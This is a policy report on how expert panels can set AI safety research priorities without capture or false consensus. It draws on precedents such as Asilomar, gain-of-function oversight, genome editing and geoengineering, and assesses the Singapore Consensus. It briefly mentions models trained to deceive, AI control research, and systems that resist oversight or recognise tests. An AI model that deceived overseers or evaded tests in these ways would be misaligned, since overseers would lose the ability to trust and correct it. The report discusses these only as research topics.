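# How expert consensus bodies can set AI safety research priorities without capture or false consensus

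## What is an expert consensus body, and how does it reach a conclusion?

An expert consensus body is a group of experts appointed or convened by an institution to issue a joint statement on what the evidence shows or what to do about it. Governments have long turned to such bodies on questions that officials cannot judge alone, such as whether a vaccine is safe. They now also ask them about artificial intelligence, including which AI safety research should receive limited money and staff. The people who know enough to choose well often work for an AI company, run a laboratory that could receive the funding, or have argued for years for one approach. The InterAcademy Partnership acknowledges in its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* that the most competent people in a field often hold positions that look like conflicts of interest, and that these positions may also give them knowledge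 a panel needs.

Much of the competition for funds is over alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals and follow the constraints their developers and users intend. The field has several research agendas, each with its own questions and methods, that compete for the same money and people. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to learn what it is doing without relying on its output. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise AI systems whose output is too long or too difficult for a person to check unaided. AI control researchers assume that a model may not be aligned and look for safeguards that would work anyway. Strictly speaking, control is related to alignment research rather than part of it, but it draws on the same budgets. Others would rather build a different kind of system. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*,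 from the think tank New Lines Institute, calls for the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years in safety-critical "neuro-symbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic. By contrast, the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended $100,000 for one professor's work on AI control and scalable oversight. The neuro-symbolic programme would cost as much as 15,000 grants of that size, and governments have no common measure for comparing their value.

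### Four kinds of body

Expert bodies differ most in who appoints the members and who has to approve the text.

A scientific academy appoints the members of an academy committee, and both the committee and the academy sign off on the report. The best-known academy that does this is the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private institution that Congress chartered in 1863. Outside sponsors pay for its studies but have no say over the final wording.

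Governments have a much larger role in intergovernmental assessments, such as those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES. According to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports. The process is slow, with an IPCC cycle taking six to seven years and an IPBES cycle three, but it makes it harder for a government to disown a summary it has approved.

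Governments can also nominate the experts and then leave a chair and a team of writers to settle the text. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, works this way. The United Nations' new forty-member scientific panel on AI is similar but has two cochairs. Its founding resolution left so much open that the cochairs and vice-chairs must write the rules of procedure themselves, as Oweke points out.

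The loosest arrangement is the convened conference, where an organiser invites people to a meeting and they produce a statement. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began a medical programme of this kind in 1977. According to NIH's *About the Consensus Development Program*, the institutes held a conference when strong evidence on a medical topic existed but was not yet widely used in clinical practice. A conference can produce its statement in days because no government or academy has to approve it line by line, but this also makes the choice of participants more important.

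### A National Academies study, step by step

The academy committee has the most fully documented procedure. Its main product is the consensus study, a report in which the committee's appointed members agree on findings and recommendations. Outside reviewers check the report before its release.

A National Academies study usually begins with a sponsor. Federal agencies pay for most studies, and states and foundations pay for others. Academies staff and board members negotiate with the sponsor over the study's duration, its cost and the statement of task, which is the written question the committee must answer. A governing board committee must approve the result. According to the National Academies' *Our Study Process*, this review often changes the task and occasionally leads the Academies to decline a study because the question is badly framed. The sponsor has no control over how the study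 runs once the task and budget are final, but by then it has helped write the statement of task, which sets the study's scope and determines what expertise the committee needs. A committee that finds its task inadequate can petition to change it. The Academies examine these petitions carefully because a committee that is well balanced for one question may be badly balanced for another.

Staff then collect names from many sources and put together a slate. Sponsors may suggest people, but the president of the National Academy of Sciences makes the final decision, according to the National Academies' *Program Sponsors*. A typical committee has 10 to 20 unpaid members, who serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their employers.

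At this stage the appointments are provisional. The Academies post the names and short biographies. They also open a comment period of 20 calendar days under a federal law on advisory committees, according to the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project*. Anyone can write in to say that the committee lacks some expertise or leans too far one way. Meanwhile the members fill in confidential forms about their financial ties and public positions, and they discuss the answers in closed session at the first meeting. Final approval comes after that discussion.

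The committee gathers its evidence largely in public. It holds open meetings, invites testimony, reads the literature, and keeps papers submitted by outsiders in a file that the public can inspect. It then deliberates in closed meetings and keeps its discussions and drafts confidential, to keep sponsors and interest groups from pressuring the members. The public learns only who attended the closed meetings and what topics they discussed.

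Committee members reach agreement in closed meetings, without a formula. Individual members often draft chapters, but the whole committee is the author of record. Members discuss and revise the draft until they all say they are satisfied with it, and only then does it go out for review. Most committees end up unanimous, according to the Academies' 2005 booklet for new members, which EPA's *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016) reproduces. The booklet advises members to strive for consensus, but "not at the cost of substantially weakening their analyses and conclusions", and adds that an honest account of a disagreement may be worth more than a unanimous conclusion too limited to be useful. A member who still disagrees has the right to publish a dissent.

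Next, a second group of experts reads the draft. The committee does not know who wrote which comment. In their current guidelines, the National Academies ask reviewers to judge whether the evidence and arguments are sound and whether the report answers its task, "not whether they concur with the findings". The committee has to respond to the comments but need not accept them, and one or two independent monitors decide whether the responses are adequate. Older guidelines in the EPA compilation list failure to document conclusions and recommendations well enough as the most common fault in drafts. After sign-off, the report goes to the sponsor, who cannot ask for changes, and to the public. The reviewers' names are released with the report, but their comments are never made public.

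This process usually takes six to 18 months, and broad or complex studies take longer. Costs vary with the task. As an indication of scale, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $309,441 to the National Academies for research on machine learning in safety-critical environments. The same foundation paid for a consensus study on that subject, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Sponsors can also buy faster products, such as a "rapid expert consultation" on a narrow question, but the National Academies tell them that these contain no consensus findings, conclusions or recommendations.

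### "What is known?" and "What should come next?"

The procedure is better suited to assessing evidence than to setting priorities. If a committee is assessing how often today's interpretability tools catch a model that researchers have trained to deceive, its members may interpret the results differently, but a reviewer can look those results up. Setting priorities means deciding what to study next, such as whether the coming year's money should go to interpretability or to AI control. Committee members could agree about every published experiment and still disagree about that.

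Experts could disagree about the odds of success, because research priorities rest on guesses about work that nobody has done yet. Suppose, for illustration, that spending $10 million on agenda A would raise its chance of yielding a usable method from 20 to 30 percent, while spending the same amount on agenda B would raise its chance from 2 to 4 percent. The gain is ten percentage points for A and two for B, so A is the better buy unless success with B would be worth more than five times as much, perhaps because B would still work on far more capable systems. The published literature may help a little in estimating the percentages, but it can't settle how much each success would be worth. That depends on which harms one most wants to prevent, and on how much weight a remote catastrophe should get compared with a smaller harm that is already happening.

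Medicine has the same problem. An Academies committee recently reviewed how the United States spends its biomedical research money and reached the conclusion in the headline of Medical Economics' *Biomedical research money should go toward greatest disease burden*. That principle is reasonable, but it would be just as reasonable to favor research where the science is most ready to advance, or rare diseases that drug companies ignore. More data on disease would not settle which principle to choose.

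The National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work* commits them to avoiding projects that would require them to make value judgements and to turning down work for which the evidence base is insufficient. Read strictly, this would rule out much priority-setting in a field as young as alignment, yet the Academies do draw up research agendas. Their 2025 machine-learning study devotes a chapter to an agenda for bringing machine learning and safety engineering together. That is about the closest they have come to the subject of this report. Kearney's overview, *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*, last updated in September 2026, highlights studies on jobs and biotechnology and a consultation on cybersecurity, but none on alignment. The Academies' review guidelines offer a more workable rule, which allows a report to base conclusions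 on value judgements or the committee's collective opinion if it acknowledges this and gives adequate reasons.

Assessment involves value judgements too. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress until 1995, tried to stay neutral by laying out policy options without recommending any. Even so, the policy scholar Richard Sclove, whom the Congressional Research Service quotes in *The Office of Technology Assessment*, argued that its studies obscured the value judgements that go into framing any such study. Somebody has to decide which effects count and by what criteria. Ranking research depends on value judgements to a much greater degree, which bears on whether consensus is the right goal. In *Effective Science and Technology Advice for Congress*, Blair (2019), who had been an executive at the Office of Technology Assessment and later at the Academies, told a House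 committee that the consensus process narrows the range of views on policy questions. It has to exclude people with conflicts of interest, and a committee can only go so far in reconciling deep ideological differences in one agreed text. He thought the problem solvable, but it is clearly worse for a panel that ranks research than for one that reviews it.

### Capture and false consensus

Expert bodies can fail by serving somebody's interest, or by overstating how far their members agree.

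Capture is a tilt in a body's membership, questions, evidence or conclusions toward an interested party, whether or not anyone intends it. Sometimes it is deliberate. In *Advancing Scientific Integrity Through Federal Advisory Committees*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, accuses officials under President George W. Bush of pushing out members of an advisory committee and installing replacements to block stricter lead-poisoning standards. Unintended capture is harder to spot. For example, a sponsor might word a statement of task around the kind of research it already funds, and a scrupulous committee would then answer the question as written.

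A conflict of interest is a financial or other interest that could impair a member's judgement on the matter at hand. In 2021 an Academies committee advised against an effort to recoup millions of dollars for drugs that go to waste, a conclusion that suited drug makers. The blog post *National Academy of Sciences scandal and the concept of countervailing power* (2021) quotes a later Kaiser Health News investigation, which found that one member had received $1.4 million for serving on a pharmaceutical company's board in 2019. The payment was a conflict of interest because it could have impaired the member's judgement, even though it does not prove that the member's or the committee's views would otherwise have been different. The convening body has an institutional conflict of interest if it has such an interest itself, for example a donation from a company that its report will affect.

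An intellectual commitment is a member's prior stake in a view or a research programme, and it need not involve money. The National Academies named a provisional committee to examine whether federally funded research still needs monkeys and other primates. In *National Academies' Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria*, the Animal Welfare Institute, which campaigns on the issue, counted 10 of the 13 members as having used animals in their own research. That is a fair objection, but it is also fair to reply that people who have done such work know best what it is good for. The Academies do not treat a point of view as a conflict in itself, and try to balance it with other members' views. An alignment panel would face the same problem if it asked interpretability researchers how much interpretability research is needed.

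False consensus is reported agreement that is wider or firmer than the members' own judgements. Imagine a committee of twelve in which seven members would fund AI control first, three would rank it equal with two other agendas, and two think it is a distraction. All twelve sign a report that reads "the committee recommends that funders give priority to AI control", because the wording is tolerable and the deadline is near. A minister reading it would think the committee was unanimous, when only seven of the twelve put AI control first. This can happen even if no member has a financial interest.

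## What happened when expert bodies advised on earlier contested technologies?

Expert committees dealt with awkward compromises and members who had a stake in the outcome long before anyone asked them about AI. Recombinant DNA, gain-of-function research on pathogens, human genome editing and solar geoengineering are useful precedents. In each field, scientists advised on whether and how research should proceed while most of the dangers were still speculative.

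### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms and put the result, called recombinant DNA, into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some biologists worried that an altered strain might escape and spread a gene for antibiotic resistance or a piece of a cancer virus. In 1973 they asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the risk, and the Academy gave the job to a committee led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist.

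In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to the journal *Science*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They also wanted the director of NIH to set up an advisory committee, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", because there were few experimental data.

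The eleven signatories were insiders, and the letter's footnotes credit some of the experiments behind it to Herbert Boyer, Stanley Cohen, David Hogness and Ronald Davis. According to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*, the panel expected *E. coli* to remain central to molecular biologists' work. That November, Stanford University applied for a patent on the method Boyer and Cohen had developed. Still, the signatories asked for a halt to experiments that they and their colleagues wanted to do. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium.

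The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Its main question was whether to end the pause and, if so, how to do the work with the least risk to laboratory staff, the public and other species. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues write in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that they invited people the session chairs had picked, people who were doing or planning recombinant DNA research, and experts on the possible hazards. They did not seek official representatives of governments or scientific bodies. Of the 155 people who came, 83 were from American institutions, 51 were from abroad and 21 were journalists.

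Working groups had drafted papers before the meeting. The organisers wrote a provisional statement at the end of the third day. On the last day the participants debated it section by section and voted on amendments by a show of hands. They argued over how large the risks were and what to do about them, but an overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could resume under safeguards. The organisers then redrafted the text to reflect the votes and later written comments. In the published version the participants acknowledged that their assessments of the risks might differ, but they reported no vote counts or dissents. The participants had not discussed how anyone would monitor compliance, so the organisers sent the Academy an outline of their own.

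The summary statement of the Asilomar Conference matched the strictness of containment to the estimated risk, using four levels. Minimal-risk work needed little more than lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench. For low-risk work, laboratories also had to restrict access and stop workers from sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth. Moderate-risk work required gloves, a laboratory kept at lower air pressure than its surroundings, and bacteria that could barely multiply outside it. Copying random pieces of monkey DNA in bacteria, for example, counted as moderate-risk because primate DNA might contain hidden viruses that could infect people. High-risk work required air locks, showers, and filtered or incinerated exhaust air. The participants put off some experiments altogether, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or DNA that contained toxin genes.

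They also set some research priorities, calling for more work on bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory and on how well ordinary laboratory strains survived outside it. They admitted that molecular biologists did not usually do the second kind of experiment and would have to collaborate with specialists in infection or microbial ecology. This is a good example of experts identifying a need outside their own research programmes.

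NIH issued guidelines in 1976, made compliance a condition of its grants, and relaxed the rules from the late 1970s as the feared hazards failed to appear. The framework remained in place after almost all of the original worries had faded, and NIH did not publish a draft policy to replace it until August 2026 (NIH, 2026). The draft covers all biohazards and reduces paperwork for low-risk research.

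Asilomar's defenders can point to its speed and flexibility. The conference took place only seven months after the letter, and the participants called their risk ratings interim and expected to revise them up or down. Critics object to who decided and what they left out. Russo, in *Reconsidering Asilomar*, describes the participants as an "elite group" of scientists, policymakers and journalists. The programme had a session on ethical and legal concerns, but the final statement is about accidents and does not mention biological weapons or altering human genes.

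The later relaxation is hard to reconcile with a simple account of capture. The scientists had overestimated the hazards, and if they had only wanted to protect their work, they would have played them down. But the remedy they chose, containment, also let most of them go back to work within months. Nobody knows whether a broader group would have asked for something else.

### Gain-of-function research on pathogens

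Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as the ability to spread through the air between mammals. The best-known experiments, from 2011, made H5N1 bird flu spread this way between ferrets. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for work that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals by the respiratory route. Pandora Report's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2024) recounts that the White House wanted a deliberative process to produce a new funding policy and end the pause.

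The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), the official advisory body on gain-of-function studies, had to advise on the design and conduct of a risk and benefit assessment, and then recommend a way to evaluate proposed experiments (*Working Paper on Gain of Function Studies*, 2015). Its voting members were outside experts, and officials from agencies such as the FBI and the State Department sat with them. The board reviewed its conflict-of-interest rules at the start of its May meeting (NSABB, 2016).

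The rules covered the members, but NIH itself had a conflict of interest because it funded research of the kind in dispute. It also commissioned the risk assessment and an ethical analysis, and it helped pay for a symposium on the board's draft, according to the funding note in Millett, Husbands and colleagues' *Gain-of-Function Research*. None of this shows that NIH biased the result, and someone had to fund the work. But critics of the research had no comparable budget for their own assessment.

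Supporters and critics of the experiments disagreed widely about the risks. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of starting a pandemic. The virologist Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, replied that with his laboratory's precautions, an infection should spread to anyone else less than once in a billion years. Even the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures is about 100,000 times higher than that. Much of the gap arose because Lipsitch and Inglesby started from accident records across many laboratories, while Fouchier accounted for the safeguards in his own.

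They disagreed about the benefits too. Supporters said that the experiments could show which mutations to look for in wild viruses and help manufacturers prepare vaccines. Critics answered that public health agencies sampled too few wild viruses to use this information, that a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus, and that safer experiments could answer most of the same questions. Better accident statistics would not have settled this disagreement, because it was about what the research was for.

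The contractor, Gryphon Scientific, spent eight months on the assessment, which covered accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits separately. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, explains that the team aimed to measure how risk changes when a laboratory moves from a natural strain to a modified one. This approach sensibly avoided the dispute over absolute numbers, but it left open the important question of how serious the risk was to begin with.

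The preface to NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) records that the board discussed its draft in public in January 2016, took it to the symposium in March, and brought a revised version to its May meeting. The board's central finding was that studies likely to enhance a potential pandemic pathogen might benefit public health but also carried significant risks. It recommended extra review before funding for the small share of experiments that raised the greatest concern, rather than a general ban. Both camps could accept this because it left the hard judgement to whoever reviewed each proposal.

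The White House issued guidance along these lines in January 2017, and NIH ended the pause that December. Over the next few years, the health department's special review panel reviewed only a handful of projects, which critics took as evidence that its remit was too narrow. After Covid-19 emerged, people argued over whether the virus had leaked from a laboratory. COLA's *Overseeing Gain of Function Research in the U.S* (2023) connects that argument with the board's decision to revisit its advice. In 2023 the board recommended widening the definition of research that needs review, and the federal government issued a broader policy in 2024.

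The White House has since gone much further. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which carries out a 2025 presidential order, replaces all the earlier policies. It bars federal money for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. These outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it to infect new hosts, and recreating an extinct one. If an experiment might produce one of the seven, an independent review body must confirm that it falls outside the ban before an agency can fund it. Researchers must declare in writing whether the ban covers their work, and they and their institutions can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years if they violate the policy. The policy leaves privately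 funded research to a working group. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and the 2025 suspension of possibly dangerous projects stays in force until both that guidance and the review system are in place.

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH welcomes this as the first explicit prohibition. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would hold back work on infectious disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, was also dissatisfied and told reporters that the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Forty projects had been on hold since 2025, about half of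 them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

His complaint stems from a disagreement that virologists and their critics could not resolve in 2016. They differed on how likely a bad outcome is, how much harm it would do, and whether the benefit of a possible medicine outweighs that harm. To decide whether an experiment falls under the ban, each researcher now has to make a first judgement on these questions under threat of penalties.

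### Human genome editing

CRISPR, a tool that lets scientists change chosen stretches of DNA fairly cheaply, raised the prospect of editing human embryos. A child who grows from an edited embryo can pass the change on to later generations, so the practice is also called heritable or germline editing. The National Academies appointed a committee of 22 scientists, doctors, lawyers and ethicists to advise on the science, ethics and governance of human genome editing. The committee reported in February 2017, without a published dissent.

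The committee wrote that clinical trials of starting pregnancies with edited embryos might be permissible one day, rather than recommending a ban. Much more research would have to come first, and the trials would have to meet a long list of conditions. These included the absence of reasonable alternatives, "credible" data from earlier studies, and "reliable oversight mechanisms". Doctors could edit only genes "convincingly demonstrated" to cause a serious disease or strongly predispose people to it. Begley (2019), in *For Rules on Creating 'CRISPR babies' from Edited Embryos*, summarizes the advice as proceeding with extreme caution if society agrees.

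In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui told a summit in Hong Kong that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. He also said he had followed the 2017 guidelines. Richard Hynes, who had co-chaired the committee behind those guidelines, called this a shock.

He Jiankui had not met the conditions on any fair reading. He edited a gene that does not cause a disease, and doctors already had an established way to keep a father's HIV from infecting his children. Begley leaves open whether He believed his own claim or was trying to spread the blame. Either way, the committee's wording made the claim possible. "Credible" and "reliable" have no fixed threshold, and the committee had named nobody to decide whether a project had passed, so a scientist who wanted to go ahead could judge his own project. The phrase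 "might be permitted" probably contributed too. Committee members who opposed heritable editing could read it as "not for a long time" and supporters could read it as "yes, eventually", so both could sign.

The Hong Kong summit's organisers nearly repeated the pattern. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* calls the claim "deeply disturbing" and then proposes a pathway toward clinical trials. But it also asks for enforceable standards, which the 2017 list lacked.

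Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist on the 2017 panel, said afterwards that some members had discussed the need for more detailed guidelines. In Begley's article, Victor Dzau, president of the National Academy of Medicine, said, "We can't leave things as they were in 2017." The US academies and Britain's Royal Society convened an international commission, which reported in 2020. Its members came from ten countries, and its backers included NIH, the Rockefeller Foundation and the Wellcome Trust.

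The commission was far more specific. It said that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could make precise changes reliably and without unwanted changes elsewhere in the DNA. No laboratory could do that at the time. It recommended limiting the first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene, in couples with little or no other chance of having a healthy genetic child. It also proposed an international scientific panel to judge whether the technique had met the standard, and a way for people to report rogue projects. It left each country to decide whether to allow heritable editing at all, so the ethical question remained open. That question came up again in September 2026, when an opinion piece in *Trends in Genetics*, co-written by the entrepreneur Cathy Tie, brought heritable editing back under intense scrutiny.

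### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting more sunlight back to space or letting more heat escape. One method is to spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere, much as a large volcanic eruption does. Solar geoengineering would not remove greenhouse gases, so if a country used it to mask a lot of warming and then suddenly stopped, temperatures would jump. Many people also fear that the prospect of a technical fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

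The National Academies reviewed the science in 2015, then asked a new committee, led by the climate scientist Chris Field, to update that review and recommend how to set up a research programme, what it should study and who should govern it. Of the four cases, this is the closest to setting priorities for AI safety research, because the committee had to produce a research agenda and a budget.

The National Academies' *Reflecting Sunlight* (2021) recommends spending $100 million to $200 million on solar geoengineering research over five years, starting small and growing, plus about 20 percent more for governance and public engagement. The US government had spent about $7 million on the subject from 2008 to 2018, according to an estimate that an American Institute of Physics article took from the report. The same article puts the federal global change research programme at about $2.5 billion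 a year. Even the upper figure, which averages $40 million a year, would have been less than 2 percent of that. The committee kept the sum small to avoid drawing money from other climate research or feeding fears of a slippery slope toward deployment.

It also tried to address those fears through the programme's design, which would include a public registry, a code of conduct and regular reviews, with "exit ramps" at which funders could stop. Outdoor experiments could release only small amounts of material, well below what fireworks or commercial aircraft emit. In the National Academies' *New Report Says U.S. Should Cautiously Pursue Solar Geoengineering Research*, Field, the committee's chair, presented stopping as a real possibility, since the research could show that the idea was not worth pursuing. But the report's summary doesn't specify any finding that would trigger an exit. After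 five years the programme would also have a community of researchers with careers to protect, a danger the committee itself pointed out. Funders can stop a programme much more easily if they have agreed beforehand what would count as failure.

Supporters of research were pleased. *The US National Academies on Solar Geoengineering Research and Governance* (2021), which the environmental law specialist Ted Parson wrote with Corbett and colleagues, called the report an important landmark. Opponents thought the committee had answered the wrong question. In January 2022 the political scientist Frank Biermann and more than 60 other scholars launched a campaign for an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering. They asked governments to refuse public money for developing the technology, ban outdoor experiments and patents, and never deploy it. They argued mainly that no fair system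 of world government exists to control the planet's temperature, and that research would make deployment seem normal in the meantime.

More science could not settle the disagreement between these positions, and the committee itself wrote that research cannot resolve differences in fundamental values. But it had been asked how to set up a programme. Someone who thinks there should be no programme has little to contribute to a committee with that task, however carefully the Academies balance its membership.

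Neither side got what it wanted. Congress gave the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration several million dollars a year for related research in the early 2020s, but no federal programme on the recommended scale had followed by the end of 2025. Harvard researchers gave up a planned stratospheric experiment in 2024 after years of opposition. The largest public commitment came from Britain, where the Advanced Research and Invention Agency put about £57 million into a programme that includes small outdoor tests. Stardust, a private company that wants to develop reflective particles, raised $60 million in 2025 without needing an academy's approval or having to set conditions for ending its research.

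### What the cases share, and where AI differs

All four bodies supported going ahead under conditions, at least eventually. That may have been the right answer each time, but it is also the answer one would expect from a group that draws heavily on people in the field and has to agree on a text, because the optimists get their research and the worried members get their safeguards. The results depended on how precise the conditions were and who enforced them. Asilomar's containment levels specified which kind of laboratory a scientist should use, and NIH could enforce them by withholding grants. The 2017 conditions on embryo editing were vague and had no one to enforce them.

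NIH could enforce its rules because it paid for so much of the research. Funding gives governments much less leverage in AI, because private companies build the most capable systems, fund their own research, and decide how much access outsiders get. If a panel persuaded a government to fund interpretability research, for example, the researchers might still need a company's permission to study the models that matter most. Even in biology, the government has had trouble applying its rules to privately funded research, as the issue left unresolved in the 2026 policy shows.

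Recombinant DNA was also at an earlier stage when experts advised on it. The Asilomar participants could write that there had "as yet been no practical application" of it. A pause delayed some experiments but deprived the public of little at the time. AI products are already in wide use, and companies release new ones while a committee is still recruiting members. If an alignment panel defers a hard question, people continue using the technology in the meantime.

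The earlier bodies were also mostly asked whether certain research or its use was too dangerous, and under what safeguards it could proceed, whereas a panel on alignment has to choose among research agendas that are all supposed to reduce danger. The geoengineering committee came closest to doing this. It listed 13 groups of research topics but did not rank them, and it recommended supporting all of them equitably from the start, which is little help to a funder who can afford only four.

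## Which bodies set AI safety research priorities today, and how?

The Singapore Consensus is the closest thing to an international list of priorities for AI safety research. A conference of researchers, company staff and officials produced it in 2025 and revised it in 2026. Other bodies influence what researchers work on in different ways. The International AI Safety Report assesses the evidence about risks and safeguards, the US National Academies answer questions from sponsors, and funders such as the UK's Alignment Project choose projects directly.

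| | Who chooses the people | Who has the last word | Output | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus | Conference organisers | Not stated; writers revise after several rounds of comments | List of research priorities | None attached |
| International AI Safety Report | Chair picks the writers; governments nominate advisers | The chair | Assessment of evidence, without policy recommendations | None attached |
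| National Academies | The Academies | The committee and the Academies | Findings and recommendations on a sponsor's question | Sponsor pays for the study but need not follow the advice |
| Alignment Project | UK AI Security Institute | The institute | Research grants | £27 million by February 2026 |

### The Singapore Consensus

The first edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) came out of a one-day conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, which Singapore hosted on 26 April 2025. The document divides technical safety research into three areas. Risk assessment covers ways to measure what an AI system can do and how much harm it might cause. Development covers building systems that behave as intended and checking that they do. Control covers monitoring systems after release and stepping in when something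 goes wrong.

They published the document on 8 May, 12 days after the conference. They could work that fast because the participants started from a draft, which a planning committee of eight academics from Canada, China, Singapore and the United States had prepared. The committee drew on the first International AI Safety Report and 13 other research frameworks, including academic surveys, a list of priority research areas from the UK AI Security Institute, and the safety agendas of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Every participant received the draft, and the writers revised it several times in response to written comments and in-person discussion.

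Starting from existing reviews saves time and makes a small group less likely to overlook an established field. But a draft steers discussion, because anyone who wanted to add a topic outside the frameworks had to argue for it from scratch. The three companies also had two chances to influence the text, through their published agendas and their employees' comments. The same is true of the academics whose surveys the committee used, so this doesn't show that the companies skewed the result.

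The second conference lasted two days in May 2026 and drew people from 13 countries. The writers updated the 2025 text with newer research, sent it to a steering committee and all participants, and again revised it over several rounds. In July they published the new edition with a companion report on how companies manage the risks of AI agents.

The steering committee had 14 members, including all eight of the 2025 planners. One of the six newcomers was an official from the Singapore agency that helped organise the conference. Another, Chris Meserole, had been an ordinary participant the year before. He heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The other contributors included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. Government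 safety institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea also sent people, as did nonprofits that compete for safety funding.

Organisations other than the developers also had a stake. Seven contributors gave their affiliation as the Future of Life Institute, which funds AI safety research and campaigns for tighter limits on AI development. Anthropic had two contributors, the most of any large American developer. All contributors took part as individuals rather than on behalf of their employers. The document lists their affiliations, but the main report contains no declarations of interest. A reader can see that Meserole works for an industry body but can't tell whether a professor on the list owns shares in an AI company or advises one.

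*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) adds a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing institutions and infrastructure for AI failures and misuse. In 2025 it was a subsection of control. The stated reason for the change is that a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

They also attach a short note to most topics on recent progress, advantages and difficulties, and some of these notes are frank. They write that it is unclear how much practical value interpretability offers beyond simpler methods. They think scalable oversight could increase the danger if developers use it to build systems that people can no longer monitor, and they describe methods for putting numerical bounds on the chance of unsafe behaviour as impractical for today's leading models. Such judgements would tell a funder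 choosing among these agendas more than a bare list would.

The document is more critical of some approaches than others. One paragraph describes "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would have no goals of its own and would block another system's actions if they looked too dangerous. Casper and Mindermann write that some approaches of this kind could guarantee the detection of unsafe actions, and they mention no drawback there. They also include such systems among the priorities for policymakers. Bengio, who proposed Scientist AI with colleagues, sits on the steering committee and founded LawZero, the nonprofit developing it. Stuart Russell, another committee member, has long worked on "assistance games", an approach in the document in which an AI system has to work out what its user wants. The writers do point out unsolved problems with that approach. Bengio and Russell are prominent enough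 that any survey of the field would probably include their work. But both are committed to particular ideas, and the document's account of its process does not explain how the writers handled those commitments.

#### What it ranks and what it leaves open

The 2026 edition calls three priorities critical in light of the past year's events:

- preventing and withstanding misuse, such as cyberattacks and sexual deepfakes;
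- making open-weight models safer, since anyone can download and alter them;
- finding tests, alignment methods and controls that still work on AI systems that resist oversight.

This is some help, but the priorities are very broad. The first one alone refers to three of the document's four areas. The document also provides a guide for policymakers, which lists the research directions that experts judge most urgent under each of seven headings, from cyberattacks to loss of control, but doesn't rank the headings against each other. Suppose a funder with £10 million is choosing between developing safety tests that a model can't recognise as tests and removing dangerous knowledge from open-weight models so that nobody can easily train it back in. Both appear among the priorities, and nothing in the main report would help the funder choose.

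Guidance may help funders most when it identifies problems where research is not the main obstacle. Casper and Mindermann write that, for sexual images of children, the science is fairly mature and the harder problem is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users can't remove. They make a similar point about watermarks, which mark content as AI-generated. Another million spent on new watermarking techniques might therefore achieve less than the same sum spent on getting companies to use existing ones.

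The main report does not record a vote, though even the participants at Asilomar held one. It also does not define how much agreement counts as "broad consensus", rank its topics overall or propose a budget. In their executive summary, Casper and Mindermann welcome "a high level of expert agreement on research priorities", but in the conclusion they acknowledge that not all contributors agree on how best to prioritise the research.

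Both statements can be true if the participants agreed that every topic belonged on the list but disagreed about which ones should come first. That seems the most likely explanation, because people give up little when they accept a long list that includes their own subject. But this agreement is much weaker than the title suggests, and readers cannot tell how many people disagreed or about which topics.

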